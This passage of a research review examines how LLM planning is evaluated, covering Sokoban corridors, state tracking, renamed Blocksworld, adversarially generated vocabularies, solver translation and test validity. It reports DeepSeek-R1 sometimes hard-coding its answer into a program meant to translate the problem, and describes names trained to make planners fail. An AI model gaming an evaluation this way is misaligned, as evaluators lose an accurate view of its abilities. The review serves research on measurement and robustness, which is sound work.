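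The prompt also asked for the move that "makes the most progress toward the goal". Every slide moves one tile a square closer to its place or a square further away, so a model that follows this instruction literally will get stuck wherever every legal move takes a tile further away. Solutions often have to pass through such positions, just as the depot workers have to start with a move that achieves neither half of the goal. The condition therefore encouraged the short-sighted strategy it was supposed to detect.

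The length of the loops could help settle the matter. The quickest way back to an earlier board without undoing a move takes 12 moves, which send three tiles once round a two-by-two square. Because each run stopped at the first repeated board, every loop was either an immediate reversal or at least 12 moves long. An immediate reversal breaks an explicit instruction, and the model had the information to avoid it. A long loop may only show that the model had no list of the boards it had visited. It would be simple to count the two kinds and to repeat the condition with such a list in the prompt.

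### Long corridors in Sokoban

Sokoban is difficult for people because some mistakes are permanent. A player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box in a corner stays there, and a careful player looks ahead before pushing. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) removes this difficulty to isolate long plans from the problem of tracking a complicated state. Each puzzle is a corridor one square wide, with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a single box in between.

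The corridors range from 5 to 100 squares, and each appears in four orientations. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, received one solved example and attempted each map eight times. Their accuracy was high in short corridors but fell quickly as length increased, eventually reaching zero. Monti and colleagues place the limit at about 25 to 30 moves and describe it as a constraint on planning ahead.

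These corridor puzzles need almost no planning. The player starts against the end wall, so the only way to go is towards the goal, and the box can't get stuck on the way. In a horizontal corridor with the goal on the right, the answer is "right" repeated the correct number of times. A model can get that wrong by miscounting the squares on the map or by losing count of the moves it has written. Recognising that the same move always works may take some insight, but no more in a corridor of 100 squares than in one of 10.

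Monti and colleagues attribute most of the failures to counting. They propose that a small, constant risk of error at each square builds up over the corridor, but accuracy that stays high and then collapses looks more like the counting limits that Dai and Fan measured.

The paper also reports a different kind of error, in which the player ends up standing on the goal as if the box weren't there. This may be miscounting too. The correct answer leaves the player one square short of the goal, and the paper's measure of the player's final position ignores walls and boxes, so an answer with one extra move would appear to put the player on the goal.

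The best evidence comes from giving a model planning software. Monti and colleagues supplied the rules of Sokoban in PDDL and asked GPT-5-mini to write only the description of each map. One program checked the description, a planner found the solution, and the model could try again after an error. With these tools, accuracy declined more slowly as the corridors grew, but the improvement was modest.

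Since the planner did all the searching, the remaining errors must have come from another step. In 320 runs, faulty PDDL syntax stopped the planner only seven times. More often, the model wrote a valid description of a corridor with the wrong length, and the planner correctly solved the wrong puzzle. GPT-5-mini did much worse with vertical corridors than with horizontal ones. Rotating a corridor changes the map's text but not the planning problem, so weak planning can't explain that difference.

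*SokoBench* therefore mainly tests counting and position tracking. This could be checked by stating the corridor's length in the prompt and accepting answers such as "right, 48 times". If accuracy then stayed high at every length, counting and position tracking would fully explain the errors on long corridors.

### Finding entries in a long record

The depot record has three entries, but a real one might have thousands. Early explanations of why models do worse on long inputs focused on retrieval failures, in which the model doesn't find the entry it needs. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested this with five models on mathematics, coding and question answering. Even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information, their performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew. Performance fell similarly when the relevant information was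 placed directly before the question, where it is trivial to find.

This complicates the use of lookup questions as a control. A model may correctly report that crate B arrived at 09:20 and still do worse on the rearrangement question because of the 5,000 other entries in the prompt. The researchers recommend having the model recite the relevant information before solving the problem, which turns a long task into a short one. In the depot example, the model would copy out the three entries about crates A, B and C before choosing any moves.

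*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) measured retrieval and state tracking in the same run. Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning switched off, kept a ledger for 400 steps. At each step it received a record with a code and two numbers, and replied with the code, the sum of the numbers and a running count of the records. If the code had appeared before, the model had to report a duplicate.

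With nothing added, the model never lost count in 8,000 steps across 20 runs. It got worse at recognising duplicates, which requires searching the earlier records, as the runs got longer. After step 200, it missed 4% of duplicates when the original was 5 or 40 steps back, but 25% when the original was 150 steps back. It also made 39 false reports of duplicates in the second half of the runs, compared with one in the first half.

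Irrelevant text had a very different effect. When Serval placed a block of it before every record, the model lost count in all 20 runs, but its handling of the current record, including the sum, showed no clear change. A single score for each step would have hidden this difference, as the original scoring program did by giving each line only one error label. Serval replaced that program after an outside review.

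He then tried to repair the count in runs of 200 steps:

| Text placed before each record | Runs with a counting error (of 20) |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Irrelevant text | 15 |
| Irrelevant text and a neutral line | 19 |
| Irrelevant text and a line with the correct count | 0 |

The neutral line was as long as the line with the count, so extra length can't explain the repair. Serval also changed one of the model's answers to make the count 10 too high. The model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs, but returned to the right one within two steps when it received a reminder before every record. It seems to have counted by adding one to the last number it had written.

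This is clear evidence that a model can fail because it loses track of the state, even when it still handles each step well. But the evidence comes from one small model that couldn't reason before answering, and the state was a number that went up by one each time. Sinha and colleagues' models lost their running total even without irrelevant text, so the perfect count in the undisturbed runs shouldn't be taken as typical.

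### Following a state as it changes

Some changes are much harder to follow than others. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts them into four levels, using ideas from algebra, and introduces a test called StateBench with up to 64,000 updates in a sequence. The levels are easiest to see in computer code, but each has a counterpart in a depot record:

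| Kind of update | In code | In a depot | Leading models on long inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set once | x = 4, never changed | Crate A weighs 25 kg | Strong |
| Replaced by a new value | x = 4, later x = 2 | Crate B is now in bay 3 | Strong |
| Changed relative to its old value | x = x + 5 | The load in bay 1 grows by 10 kg | Fall to chance |
| Exchanged with another | Swap x and y | The stacks in bays 1 and 2 change places | Fall to chance |

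The models in the last column are Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all from 2026. Their accuracy on the two harder levels fell to chance somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. An entry in the depot record takes perhaps 20 tokens, so 10,000 tokens is about 500 entries.

StateBench has good controls. It generates a sequence with swaps, then derives the easier versions from it. The second level, for example, replaces each swap with a plain statement of the resulting value. The number of variables and the positions of the updates stay the same, so neither can explain why the swaps are harder. Arithmetic can't be the whole explanation either, because swapping two values involves no sums.

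The likely reason is that the two easier levels require only retrieval. When every entry states a crate's new position, a model can find crate B from the last entry about B alone. With swaps, B's position depends on a chain of earlier entries, and one mistake anywhere in the chain can change the answer. Researchers testing state tracking therefore have to check that the final entries don't reveal the state.

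Other evidence suggests that models rely on this shortcut. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* reports that the models it examined collect the relevant information all at once at the end of the prompt, after the question has specified a box, instead of updating a representation of the boxes as they read. A planning question does less to narrow down which information is relevant, because choosing a first move in the depot requires the position of every crate.

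Architecture may be part of the problem. Most language models are transformers, which process all the words of a prompt in parallel through a fixed number of layers. StateBench trained small networks from scratch on sequences with swaps, and the transformers didn't fully learn even sequences of the lengths they had trained on. Recurrent networks, which update a stored state as they read, learned those perfectly but also failed on much longer ones. A reasoning model can partly make up for this by writing out the state as it goes, but the collapse of the leading models shows that this doesn't always work.

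### Adding entries to the depot record

A researcher can test retrieval and state tracking more directly by making the depot record longer without changing the solution. In every version below, the bays look the same at 09:25, and the shortest plan is still to move C to bay 3, then B onto C, then A onto B.

| Version | What the researcher adds | What becomes harder |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | Nothing |
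| Irrelevant entries | 500 entries about visitors, vehicle checks and tea breaks | Finding the three entries that matter |
| Cancelling entries | 500 entries about crates that arrive in the bays and leave again before 09:05 | Finding those entries and following the state |
| State supplied | The cancelling entries, then a line giving the arrangement at 09:25 | Nothing, except that the prompt is long |

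The set of legal moves is also identical throughout, so the planning problem doesn't change. If a model's score holds up with the irrelevant entries but drops with the cancelling ones, the extra state tracking is the likely cause. If the score recovers when the researcher supplies the arrangement, the model could choose the moves all along. If it doesn't recover, the length of the prompt is probably interfering with the choice of moves itself. The researcher could check this by removing the record and giving the model only the line with the arrangement and the question.

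An entry about a tea break is easy to ignore, but a delivery to bay 1 of a different depot looks much like a relevant entry, and a model that confuses the two has misread the record. Cancelling entries have to be hard to skip. If each one names a crate that has nothing to do with the goal, a model can ignore them all and look for the last mention of A, B and C. Entries such as "the stacks in bays 1 and 2 change places" prevent this if A, B and C are already in the bays when the swap happens. The researcher would therefore start the record earlier in the day and use enough swaps to return every crate to its 09:25 position.

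A separate version of the task should test crates that leave and come back. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* found that the models it studied handled removal by marking an object as gone everywhere, and confirmed that this leads to errors. A model that worked the same way might register that crate B left the depot at 08:10 but miss its return at 09:20. It would then plan as if the depot held only two crates, and its answer would look like bad planning even if the plan was sensible for those two.

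## Experiments that separate planning from parsing and wording

A model that chooses sensible moves can still score zero. In the depot, it may misread the problem and take crate A to be on top of C. It may depend on familiar names, and fail when the rules call a crate a "zorb" because it can no longer draw on what it knows about crates. Or it may answer "put C in the empty bay, then build the stack" when the scoring program accepts only three moves in a fixed notation.

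To measure how much these errors matter, researchers have changed the names in a problem, left the search to a formal solver, and asked for the answer in a different form. Each change tends to alter something else, so the results need careful interpretation.

### Mystery Blocksworld

Blocksworld is described in ordinary words that reveal much of what a solver needs to know. Someone who has never seen the puzzle can guess that a hand holding one block can't pick up another. Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues spelled out such rules in the prompt when they tested GPT-3 in *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan*, but the rules may also have appeared many times in the model's training data.

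Mystery Blocksworld, a variant from the same research group, removes these clues. It follows the same procedure as PlanBench's ordinary problems, except that a program first replaces the name of every action and every kind of fact with an unrelated word, using the same replacement throughout. The model writes its plan in the new words, and the program translates it back before checking it.

The table shows what happens to the action of picking up a block. The last column comes from a newer study in which the names were chosen to cause failures.

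| | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld | Adversarial names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Pick up | Attack | aegyptianzubruch |
| Must be true first | Clear, on the table, hand empty | Province, planet, harmony | frostyaxe, sarawhiteremoved, kilovinylord |
| Becomes true | Holding | Pain | ketozh |
| Stops being true | Clear, on the table, hand empty | Province, planet, harmony | frostyaxe, sarawhiteremoved, kilovinylord |

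Renaming leaves the structure of a problem unchanged, and every ordinary plan has a renamed counterpart of equal length. But GPT-4 solved about a third of the ordinary problems and only a few per cent of the renamed ones. Newer models handle renaming much better. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer problems when Corrêa and colleagues replaced all names with random strings.

One explanation for GPT-4's drop is that it had been completing memorised patterns, such as "pick up" followed by "stack", which the new words no longer triggered. But the renamed problem is also harder to read. The ordinary meaning of "clear" is close to its meaning in the original problem, whereas a model has to go back to the rules at every step to interpret "province". The ordinary meanings of "attack" and "pain" may also mislead the model. Random strings avoid that, but a model processes a string such as "4dmf1cmtyxgsp94g"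 as a series of fragments and has to match it exactly each time.

A researcher could help distinguish the two explanations by substituting synonyms, such as "hoist" for "pick up" and "parcel" for "block". If the score dropped as far as it does with "attack", the model had probably depended on the exact wording. If it dropped only with meaningless names, the model had depended on what the words mean, either to recall how such objects behave or to follow the rules.

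The researcher could then test separately whether the model can follow the renamed rules, by describing a situation in the new words and asking whether the action "attack" is possible, or what would be true after it. A model that gets these questions wrong will plan badly however well it searches.

### Names chosen to cause failure

Tests with random names measure how well a model performs with an arbitrary vocabulary. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) looked for the worst vocabularies by training a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, to invent names that make other models fail.

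They first trained the small model on 500 sets of names that had already caused failures at least 60% of the time. Then they used reinforcement learning, in which the small model proposed four sets of names at a time and DeepSeek-V3.2, a reasoning model, tried to solve a problem with each. A set earned 2 points if DeepSeek failed, plus up to half a point for names far in meaning from the originals. It lost 0.1 points for each name that was missing, duplicated or unchanged. Another model read DeepSeek's failed attempts and wrote hints about which names had caused trouble. A solver confirmed that every renamed problem could still be solved.

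Obadinma and Zhu chose three tasks that are normally easy for strong models. In Go To Object, an agent has to reach a particular object on a four-by-four grid. In Unlock, it has to fetch a key and open a door. The third task is Blocksworld with up to five blocks. The table gives each model's success rates with one attempt and no outside help, first with the original names, then with random English words and finally with the adversarial names.

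| Model | Go To Object | Unlock | Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97% → 94% → 29% | 83% → 73% → 14% | 89% → 56% → 33% |
| o4-mini | 100% → 94% → 60% | 93% → 57% → 16% | 92% → 44% → 40% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 92% → 76% → 70% | 59% → 47% → 26% | 91% → 28% → 22% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 98% → 94% → 81% | 83% → 80% → 55% | 93% → 21% → 12% |

In Blocksworld, random words caused most of the drop in performance for every model, and the adversarial training added fairly little. The training had a larger effect on the grid tasks, especially for DeepSeek-R1, which is closely related to the model the names were trained against. On Go To Object, DeepSeek-R1 fell to 29% while the other three models stayed between 60% and 81%. The trained names evidently exploit some weaknesses specific to DeepSeek models.

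Obadinma and Zhu report that their names can cut performance by over 70%, even for robust planning frameworks. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini with four methods on the three tasks, and the success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points in three of the 24 combinations. Two of the three used LLMFP, a framework in which the model translates a problem for a formal solver. But on the grid tasks LLMFP had no such solver, only a program for testing finished plans, so these two results don't show that strange names would still hurt performance if the model had a real solver.

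Feedback helped a great deal on Go To Object, the simplest task. With a method called ReAct, the model chooses one action at a time and receives an observation after each. Here the observation gave the agent's position and identified invalid moves, and DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 92% of the time with the adversarial names. It could choose suitable actions despite the vocabulary, at least when it could see the result of each one.

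### What the models still understood

To test whether the models understood the renamed problems, Obadinma and Zhu asked them to translate each name back into ordinary language, using only the task description. A separate model judged whether the translation captured the function of the original name. The models then attempted the problems again with their own translations.

| Model and task | Names recovered | Success before translation | Success after translation | Success with the original names |
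|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, Go To Object | 82% | 60% | 98% | 100% |
| o4-mini, Blocksworld | 49% | 40% | 64% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Blocksworld | 53% | 33% | 55% | 89% |

On Go To Object, o4-mini could work out the vocabulary and could plan, but often failed when it had to do both at once. Obadinma and Zhu conclude more generally that models understand a domain and still cannot plan in it. The Blocksworld results support this conclusion less well, because the models recovered only about half of the names. Even that figure may be too high, because the judge counted 30% to 34% of the adversarial names as similar to the originals before any translation.

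Obadinma and Zhu also say that such vocabularies force models to rely on "their pure planning capabilities". The translation experiment suggests otherwise. If a model's success rate returns almost to normal once it has readable names, the unreadable names had made the task harder to interpret, and the model did not lack planning ability. The training procedure makes this likely, because it gave every failure the same reward, whether DeepSeek chose a bad move or confused two names.

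One of the failures printed in the study looks like such a confusion. The four blocks have names such as "frostingmagneticallyslaughtered" and "bakerfibonacciaurorasuggests", and the names of actions and facts reuse fragments of these. DeepSeek-R1 wrote that perhaps the objects were not what it thought, then submitted a plan that began by lifting one block off another, though the first block wasn't on the second. Obadinma and Zhu contrast this failure with a success under another vocabulary. But the successful problem needs only four actions and the failed one needs twelve, so the names may not be the only reason for the different outcomes.

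Name length alone doesn't explain the failures. On Go To Object, the sets of names with which DeepSeek-R1 usually failed averaged about 11 characters per name, while those with which it rarely failed averaged about 16. Similarity between names may matter more. To test this, researchers could have the model translate the names into short neutral labels, such as "action 1" and "fact 3", before planning. If that restored its score, the original names had been hard to tell apart, but if only meaningful names restored it, the model had needed their meaning.

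Obadinma and Zhu have good reason to test difficult names, because business software often contains automatically generated identifiers and an attacker might rename actions deliberately. A system that fails under those conditions is unreliable whatever the cause. They also present their test as a complement to ordinary benchmarks. For measuring planning, though, random or neutral names are better, because nobody has selected them for causing failures.

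### Leaving the search to a solver

As in the Sokoban experiment, a model can describe a problem formally and leave the search to a solver. Comparing the solver's result with the model's own attempts can help show whether the model's errors come from parsing the problem or from planning.

In Obadinma and Zhu's Blocksworld experiments, LLMFP did have access to a solver, but DeepSeek-R1's success rate with LLMFP still fell from 72% to 36% when the names were replaced with random words, and to 30% with adversarial ones. A solver's search does not depend on names, so most of this drop must have come from the model's translation of the problem, before any search began.

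*Scaling LLM Planning* (Kang, 2025) tested both routes on business workflows. Kang's program, NL2Flow, generated 2,296 problems in which the model has to call a set of services in a workable order. For example, a visa service might require a passport number and an address, which another service can supply from a username. Each problem had two to five services, and no shortest plan had more than eight steps.

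Llama 3.1 405B, the best model on the solvable problems, produced a valid plan for 85% of them and a shortest plan for 69%. When Kang asked the model for a structured description in JSON, it included every required element and invented nothing. Its invalid plans are therefore unlikely to come from an inability to read the problems, although a model might read less accurately while it is also planning. Kang reports that translating the problems first and then using a planner significantly improved success rates.

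Wording and format affected the other models more. Llama 3.3 70B gave valid answers to 77% of all the problems with a detailed prompt but only 60% with a concise one. Two models trained for programming, CodeLlama 34B and DeepSeek-Coder 33B, never wrote a plan that the scoring program could read, so a score of zero would not have measured how well either model chose steps.

Producing the right format doesn't guarantee the right content either. DeepSeek-Coder's JSON was reliably valid, but on average it left out more than six elements and invented more than six others. Qwen2.5 72B, by contrast, failed to write valid JSON in over 90% of attempts, yet the program could read and score its plans. Kang tested models without built-in reasoning, all from 2025 or earlier, so the scores themselves are out of date.

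Translating a problem into a program doesn't always help. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) compared six models on logic puzzles and the calendar, trip and meeting problems of *NATURAL PLAN*. Each model either answered directly or wrote a program to find the answer, using ordinary Python or Z3, a solver for logical constraints. The models could revise a program up to five times if it crashed or found no solution.

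Solving directly worked better in about two-thirds of the 24 combinations of model and dataset. The abstract gives 15, but the numbers in the text add up to 16. For the three scheduling tasks, Amonkar and colleagues checked answers against the constraints instead of a single reference answer, so valid answers that differed from the reference weren't marked wrong.

In a sample that Amonkar and colleagues examined by hand, most of the faulty programs had copied a constraint incorrectly, for example by giving a meeting time as 9:16 instead of 9:18. Crashes were easy to repair, but a program with the wrong time runs normally and returns a wrong answer, so the model gets no signal that anything needs fixing. Larger problems have more constraints to copy. In 10 of 12 combinations, the success rate on the most constrained fifth of the problems was less than half the rate on the least constrained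 fifth.

DeepSeek-R1 sometimes worked out an answer in its reasoning and then wrote a program that printed the answer instead of translating the problem. Such a program may earn a point for translation even though the model solved the problem itself. Researchers can detect this by changing a number in the formal description and running the program again. If the answer should change but doesn't, the model probably wrote it directly into the program.

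These results seem to conflict with those of La Malfa and colleagues, who used a planner to raise GPT-5.4's average on four PlanBench domains from about 28% to over 97%. The type of problem may explain the difference. In PlanBench, a few rules apply to every problem and the search can be long, so a solver removes much of the work. A meeting problem may contain many times and places, and the model still has to copy them all correctly.

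| Solving directly | Translating for a solver | What the pattern suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Reading isn't the obstacle, though the model may have used a simple rule instead of looking ahead |
| Fails | Succeeds | The model can read the problem, but has trouble choosing moves, tracking the state or carrying out the plan |
| Succeeds | Fails | The model can read the problem, but has trouble writing the formal description |
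| Fails | Fails | The model may have misread the problem, or may have separate difficulties with planning and formal writing |

When both routes fail, comparing their errors can help identify the cause. If a model wrongly reads A as being on top of C in the depot, its own plan and the solver's may both begin with the same illegal move. That shared error would be strong evidence of a reading mistake, because the solver chooses its moves differently from the model.

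### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, started a public argument about how models should give their answers. The paper tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made steadily larger: the Tower of Hanoi, a game of jumping checkers, river crossing and Blocksworld. The models had to write out every move, and a simulator checked the list. In the Tower of Hanoi, any legal solution counted as correct.

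Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves. The accuracy of reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight discs and fell to nearly zero with more. The models also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles became very large, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop general problem-solving abilities for planning tasks.

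In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely with the language model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) objected that the models were running into limits on answer length. A tower of *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and each move takes about 10 tokens to write. Claude's limit of 64,000 tokens was therefore enough for twelve discs (about 41,000 tokens) but not thirteen (about 82,000). Lawsen also cited a model's answer that stopped partway, with a note that this was to keep it from getting too long.

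Token limits can't explain a collapse at eight discs, since the 255 moves required take only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limits and suggests that models stop early without being cut off. In a revision of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues reply that the first faulty move in an eight-disc puzzle typically came at around move 40. A model that only stopped early would leave a correct but incomplete list. The revision also leaves out the results for towers of more than twelve discs.

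The revised paper has more difficulty ruling out errors of execution. Accuracy did not improve when Shojaee and colleagues gave the models the complete algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or for the less well-known checkers puzzle. They interpret this as a further weakness in reasoning, but it is also evidence against poor planning as the cause. If the models had failed because they couldn't find the right strategy, supplying it should have helped.

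Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, avoided long answers by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. Each request began from the position the previous one had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight discs, so long answers were not the whole problem. But eight discs require at least 255 correct moves, so small errors could still add up.

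*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested the accumulation of errors more directly. The researchers asked models for only the first few moves of a ten-disc puzzle and varied the number of moves requested. They also numbered the discs in random order instead of by size, which prevents a model from copying a memorised solution. Accuracy collapsed as the number of moves grew, and the pattern fitted a formula for accumulating random errors. The fit doesn't exclude other causes, but keeping the puzzle the same size avoids a weakness of the Apple experiment, in which adding discs changed both the puzzle and the length of the answer.

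*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed more than a million moves of the Tower of Hanoi without a mistake. The system handled each move separately, sampling several answers and accepting one only when it led the others by a set number of votes. Because the researchers had divided up the task for the models, the result is evidence of reliable execution but provides little evidence about planning.

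Lawsen instead asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for fifteen discs. He reports very high accuracy, though he ran too few trials for firm conclusions. The programs took fewer than 5,000 tokens, while the full list of moves would have taken more than 300,000. This shows that the models knew the algorithm, but they may have recalled it rather than worked it out, because the program is a standard exercise in many textbooks. Shojaee and colleagues make a similar point when they explain why they didn't allow tools.

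### The impossible river crossings

In the river-crossing puzzle, several actors and their agents share a small boat. No actor may be with another person's agent unless their own agent is also there. With *N* pairs and a boat that holds *k* people, a solution exists only if

*k* ≥ 4 or *N* ≤ 2*k* − 1

Shojaee and colleagues used a three-person boat for puzzles with six or more pairs, which makes them impossible to solve. Lawsen pointed out that the models received zeros for failing to solve these puzzles. The revised paper leaves them out, but Shojaee and colleagues maintain that their conclusion stands because most models already failed with three pairs and a two-person boat, where a solution takes only 11 moves.

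Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the test with solvable puzzles only. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble when the boat held two people, so the early failures did not extend to every reasoning model of the time. It also reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four. The hardest cases had only four or five pairs and a boat for three. Few sequences of crossings obey the rules in those cases, whereas a boat for four lets a solver repeat a simple pattern.

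Lawsen also noticed that the Blocksworld prompt asked for the smallest number of moves, while the simulator accepted any valid solution. A model that followed the instructions would have attempted the much harder problem of finding a shortest plan, and might have failed on puzzles it could have solved if asked for any valid plan. Researchers should make the task in the prompt match the one they score.

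### The depot record in three formats

The same concerns apply to event records, which can reach a model in many forms. The depot record might appear in ordinary prose:

*Crate A, which weighs 25 kg, went into bay 1 at 09:05. Seven minutes later, a 40 kg crate, C, went on top of it. Crate B, at 30 kg, went into bay 2 at 09:20.*

It could also be a table:

| Time | Crate | Weight (kg) | Placed on |
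|---|---|---|---|
| 09:05 | A | 25 | Bay 1 |
| 09:12 | C | 40 | A |
| 09:20 | B | 30 | Bay 2 |

In JSON, it might look like this:

```json
[
  {"time": "09:05", "crate": "A", "kg": 25, "placed_on": "bay 1"},
  {"time": "09:12", "crate": "C", "kg": 40, "placed_on": "A"},
  {"time": "09:20", "crate": "B", "kg": 30, "placed_on": "bay 2"}
]
```

All three formats contain the same facts, so the shortest plan is the same. But a model can misread each one differently, so each needs its own comprehension check.

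| Format | Likely misreading | Comprehension check | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | Taking "it" to mean the wrong crate, or missing the relative time | What did the workers put C on, and when? | A, at 09:12 |
| Table | Taking the A in the last column for the crate that moved | Which crate did the workers move at 09:12? | C |
| JSON | Reversing the meaning of "placed_on" | In the second entry, which crate ends up underneath? | A |

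The researcher should also have the model rewrite every entry in one fixed order, such as time, crate and support. This covers the whole record and makes the three formats directly comparable. The researcher should run this check in a separate conversation, because copying out the relevant entries can improve the model's answer to the planning question.

The researcher should also check whether the model can write answers in the notation the scoring program expects. If moves must be written as "C > bay 3", for example, the researcher can describe the three correct moves in words and ask the model to write them in that notation. A model that can't do this may lose marks on the planning question even when its moves are right. The notation should be the same for all three formats, or differences in writing the answer could look like differences in reading the record.

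Suppose a model plans well from the table but badly from the prose. If it also fails the prose check, it has probably misread the record. If it passes, it can extract the facts but may not do so reliably while planning. The researcher can then give it the prose along with a correct table. If its planning score recovered, that would show that the difficulty was in extracting the facts. If the score stayed low, the prose itself might be interfering with planning, and the researcher could test whether other text of the same length has the same effect.

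## Statistical evidence on whether planning tasks share one ability

If planning is a single ability, models' scores on different planning tests should correlate more strongly with each other than with their scores on arithmetic or reading tests. Researchers can check this without altering any task by giving the same questions to many models and comparing the correlations.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

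Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, set out psychology's standard method for checking whether different tests measure the same ability. The tests must agree with each other (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). Close agreement with tests of other abilities can discredit a test.

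Scores also depend on the method of testing, so two tests may agree only because both are multiple-choice. Campbell and Fiske therefore recommend measuring several abilities by several methods and comparing all the correlations. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.) In the depot, a researcher could ask many models rearrangement and total questions, each with the record in prose and as a table. If the rearrangement questions measure planning, their scores in prose should correlate with the others like this:

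| Compared with | Same ability? | Same format? | Expected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrangement, table | Yes | No | Highest |
| Total, prose | No | Yes | Lower |
| Total, table | No | No | Lower still |

Campbell and Fiske's classic example of a failed test is a social intelligence test that R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Three of its parts, covering memory for faces, sense of humour and recognition of mental states, correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, but correlated at 0.29 to 0.40 with parts of a general mental test that used different methods. These correlations did not support treating social intelligence as a separate ability.

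Few developers of language-model benchmarks run such checks. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that about half of the papers (53.4%) offered some evidence of construct validity, 35.2% compared their benchmark with others on a similar subject, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. They started with 46,114 papers from six conferences, published up to 2024, and narrowed these to 2,189 with a keyword search and then to 522 with a language model. Experts made the final selection and answered a fixed set of questions about each paper. When two experts assessed the same paper, they agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the percentages are approximate.

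Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to benchmark developers:

- Define what the benchmark measures, and measure any sub-components separately.
- Control for unrelated skills.
- Choose representative questions.
- Acknowledge the limits of reused data.
- Prepare for contamination.
- Compare models statistically.
- Analyse the errors.
- Justify the claim that the benchmark measures its subject.

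They apply these to GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, where arithmetic errors can hide sound reasoning. They suggest that the model submit an expression and the scoring program calculate its value. For the depot's deadline question, the model would submit "09:25 + 3 × 7 minutes".

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied Campbell and Fiske's ideas to 56 benchmarks and 53 models in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Among benchmarks of capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, those testing different capabilities often ranked models as similarly as those testing the same one. In some cases, benchmarks that shared a format agreed more closely than benchmarks that shared a subject. One benchmark of social bias ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks. Similar rankings on two planning benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that both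 measure planning, unless a knowledge or arithmetic benchmark ranks the models differently.

### Item response theory

A total score hides which questions a model got right. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, uses the individual answers. In its simplest form, each model has an ability θ, each question has a difficulty *b*, and

P(correct) = σ(θ − *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ)

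A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73%. A program estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from a table of right and wrong answers.

This formula assumes that every model finds the same questions hardest. Suppose one model answers every top-crate question and fails every rearrangement question, while another does the opposite. No single scale of ability can describe both, so the researcher needs at least two abilities and a rule for combining them. A compensatory rule adds them, so strength in one makes up for weakness in the other:

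P(correct) = σ(θ₁ + θ₂ − *d*)

where *d* is the question's difficulty. A noncompensatory rule multiplies two separate chances of success, so a model needs both abilities:

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − *b*₁) × σ(θ₂ − *b*₂)

Take two invented models and a question whose difficulties are all zero:

| Model | θ₁ | θ₂ | Chance if abilities add | Chance if chances multiply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 1 | 1 | 88% | 53% |
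| Lopsided | 4 | −2 | 88% | 12% |

The product rule fits the depot better, since losing track of the crates spoils even a sound choice of moves.

### Eight kinds of question in ACPBench-Hard

Huang and colleagues used this method to ask whether planning in language models is one ability or several. They tested models on ACPBench-Hard, which has 130 questions of each of eight kinds, drawn from 13 PDDL domains, and uses a program to check the answers. The models had up to 27 billion parameters and came from three families with public weights (Qwen, Gemma and Granite). They answered directly, with a chain of thought, or with a "scratchpad", a set of files in which an AI agent recorded the states it had visited, its dead ends and its candidate answers.

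Huang and colleagues preferred a statistical model with two abilities, combined by the product rule. The first, which they call operational reasoning, covers judging which actions are possible and what they change. The second, which they call structural enumeration, covers working out what can or must happen across all the states a problem allows. The table gives the difficulty of each kind of question on each ability, with zero as the average.

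| Kind of question | Example from the depot | Operational difficulty | Structural difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| List every action possible now | The four legal first moves | +1.74 | +1.06 |
| Find the first illegal step in a plan | "A to bay 3" while C is on A | +1.51 | −1.64 |
| Choose the next action | C to bay 3 | +0.64 | −0.18 |
| Give the effects of an action | Moving C uncovers A and fills bay 3 | +0.31 | −0.85 |
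| Name a landmark (a fact that must hold at some point in every plan) | Nothing stands on A | −0.71 | +0.64 |
| Remove unnecessary steps from a plan | Drop two moves that take B to bay 3 and back | −0.81 | −3.17 |
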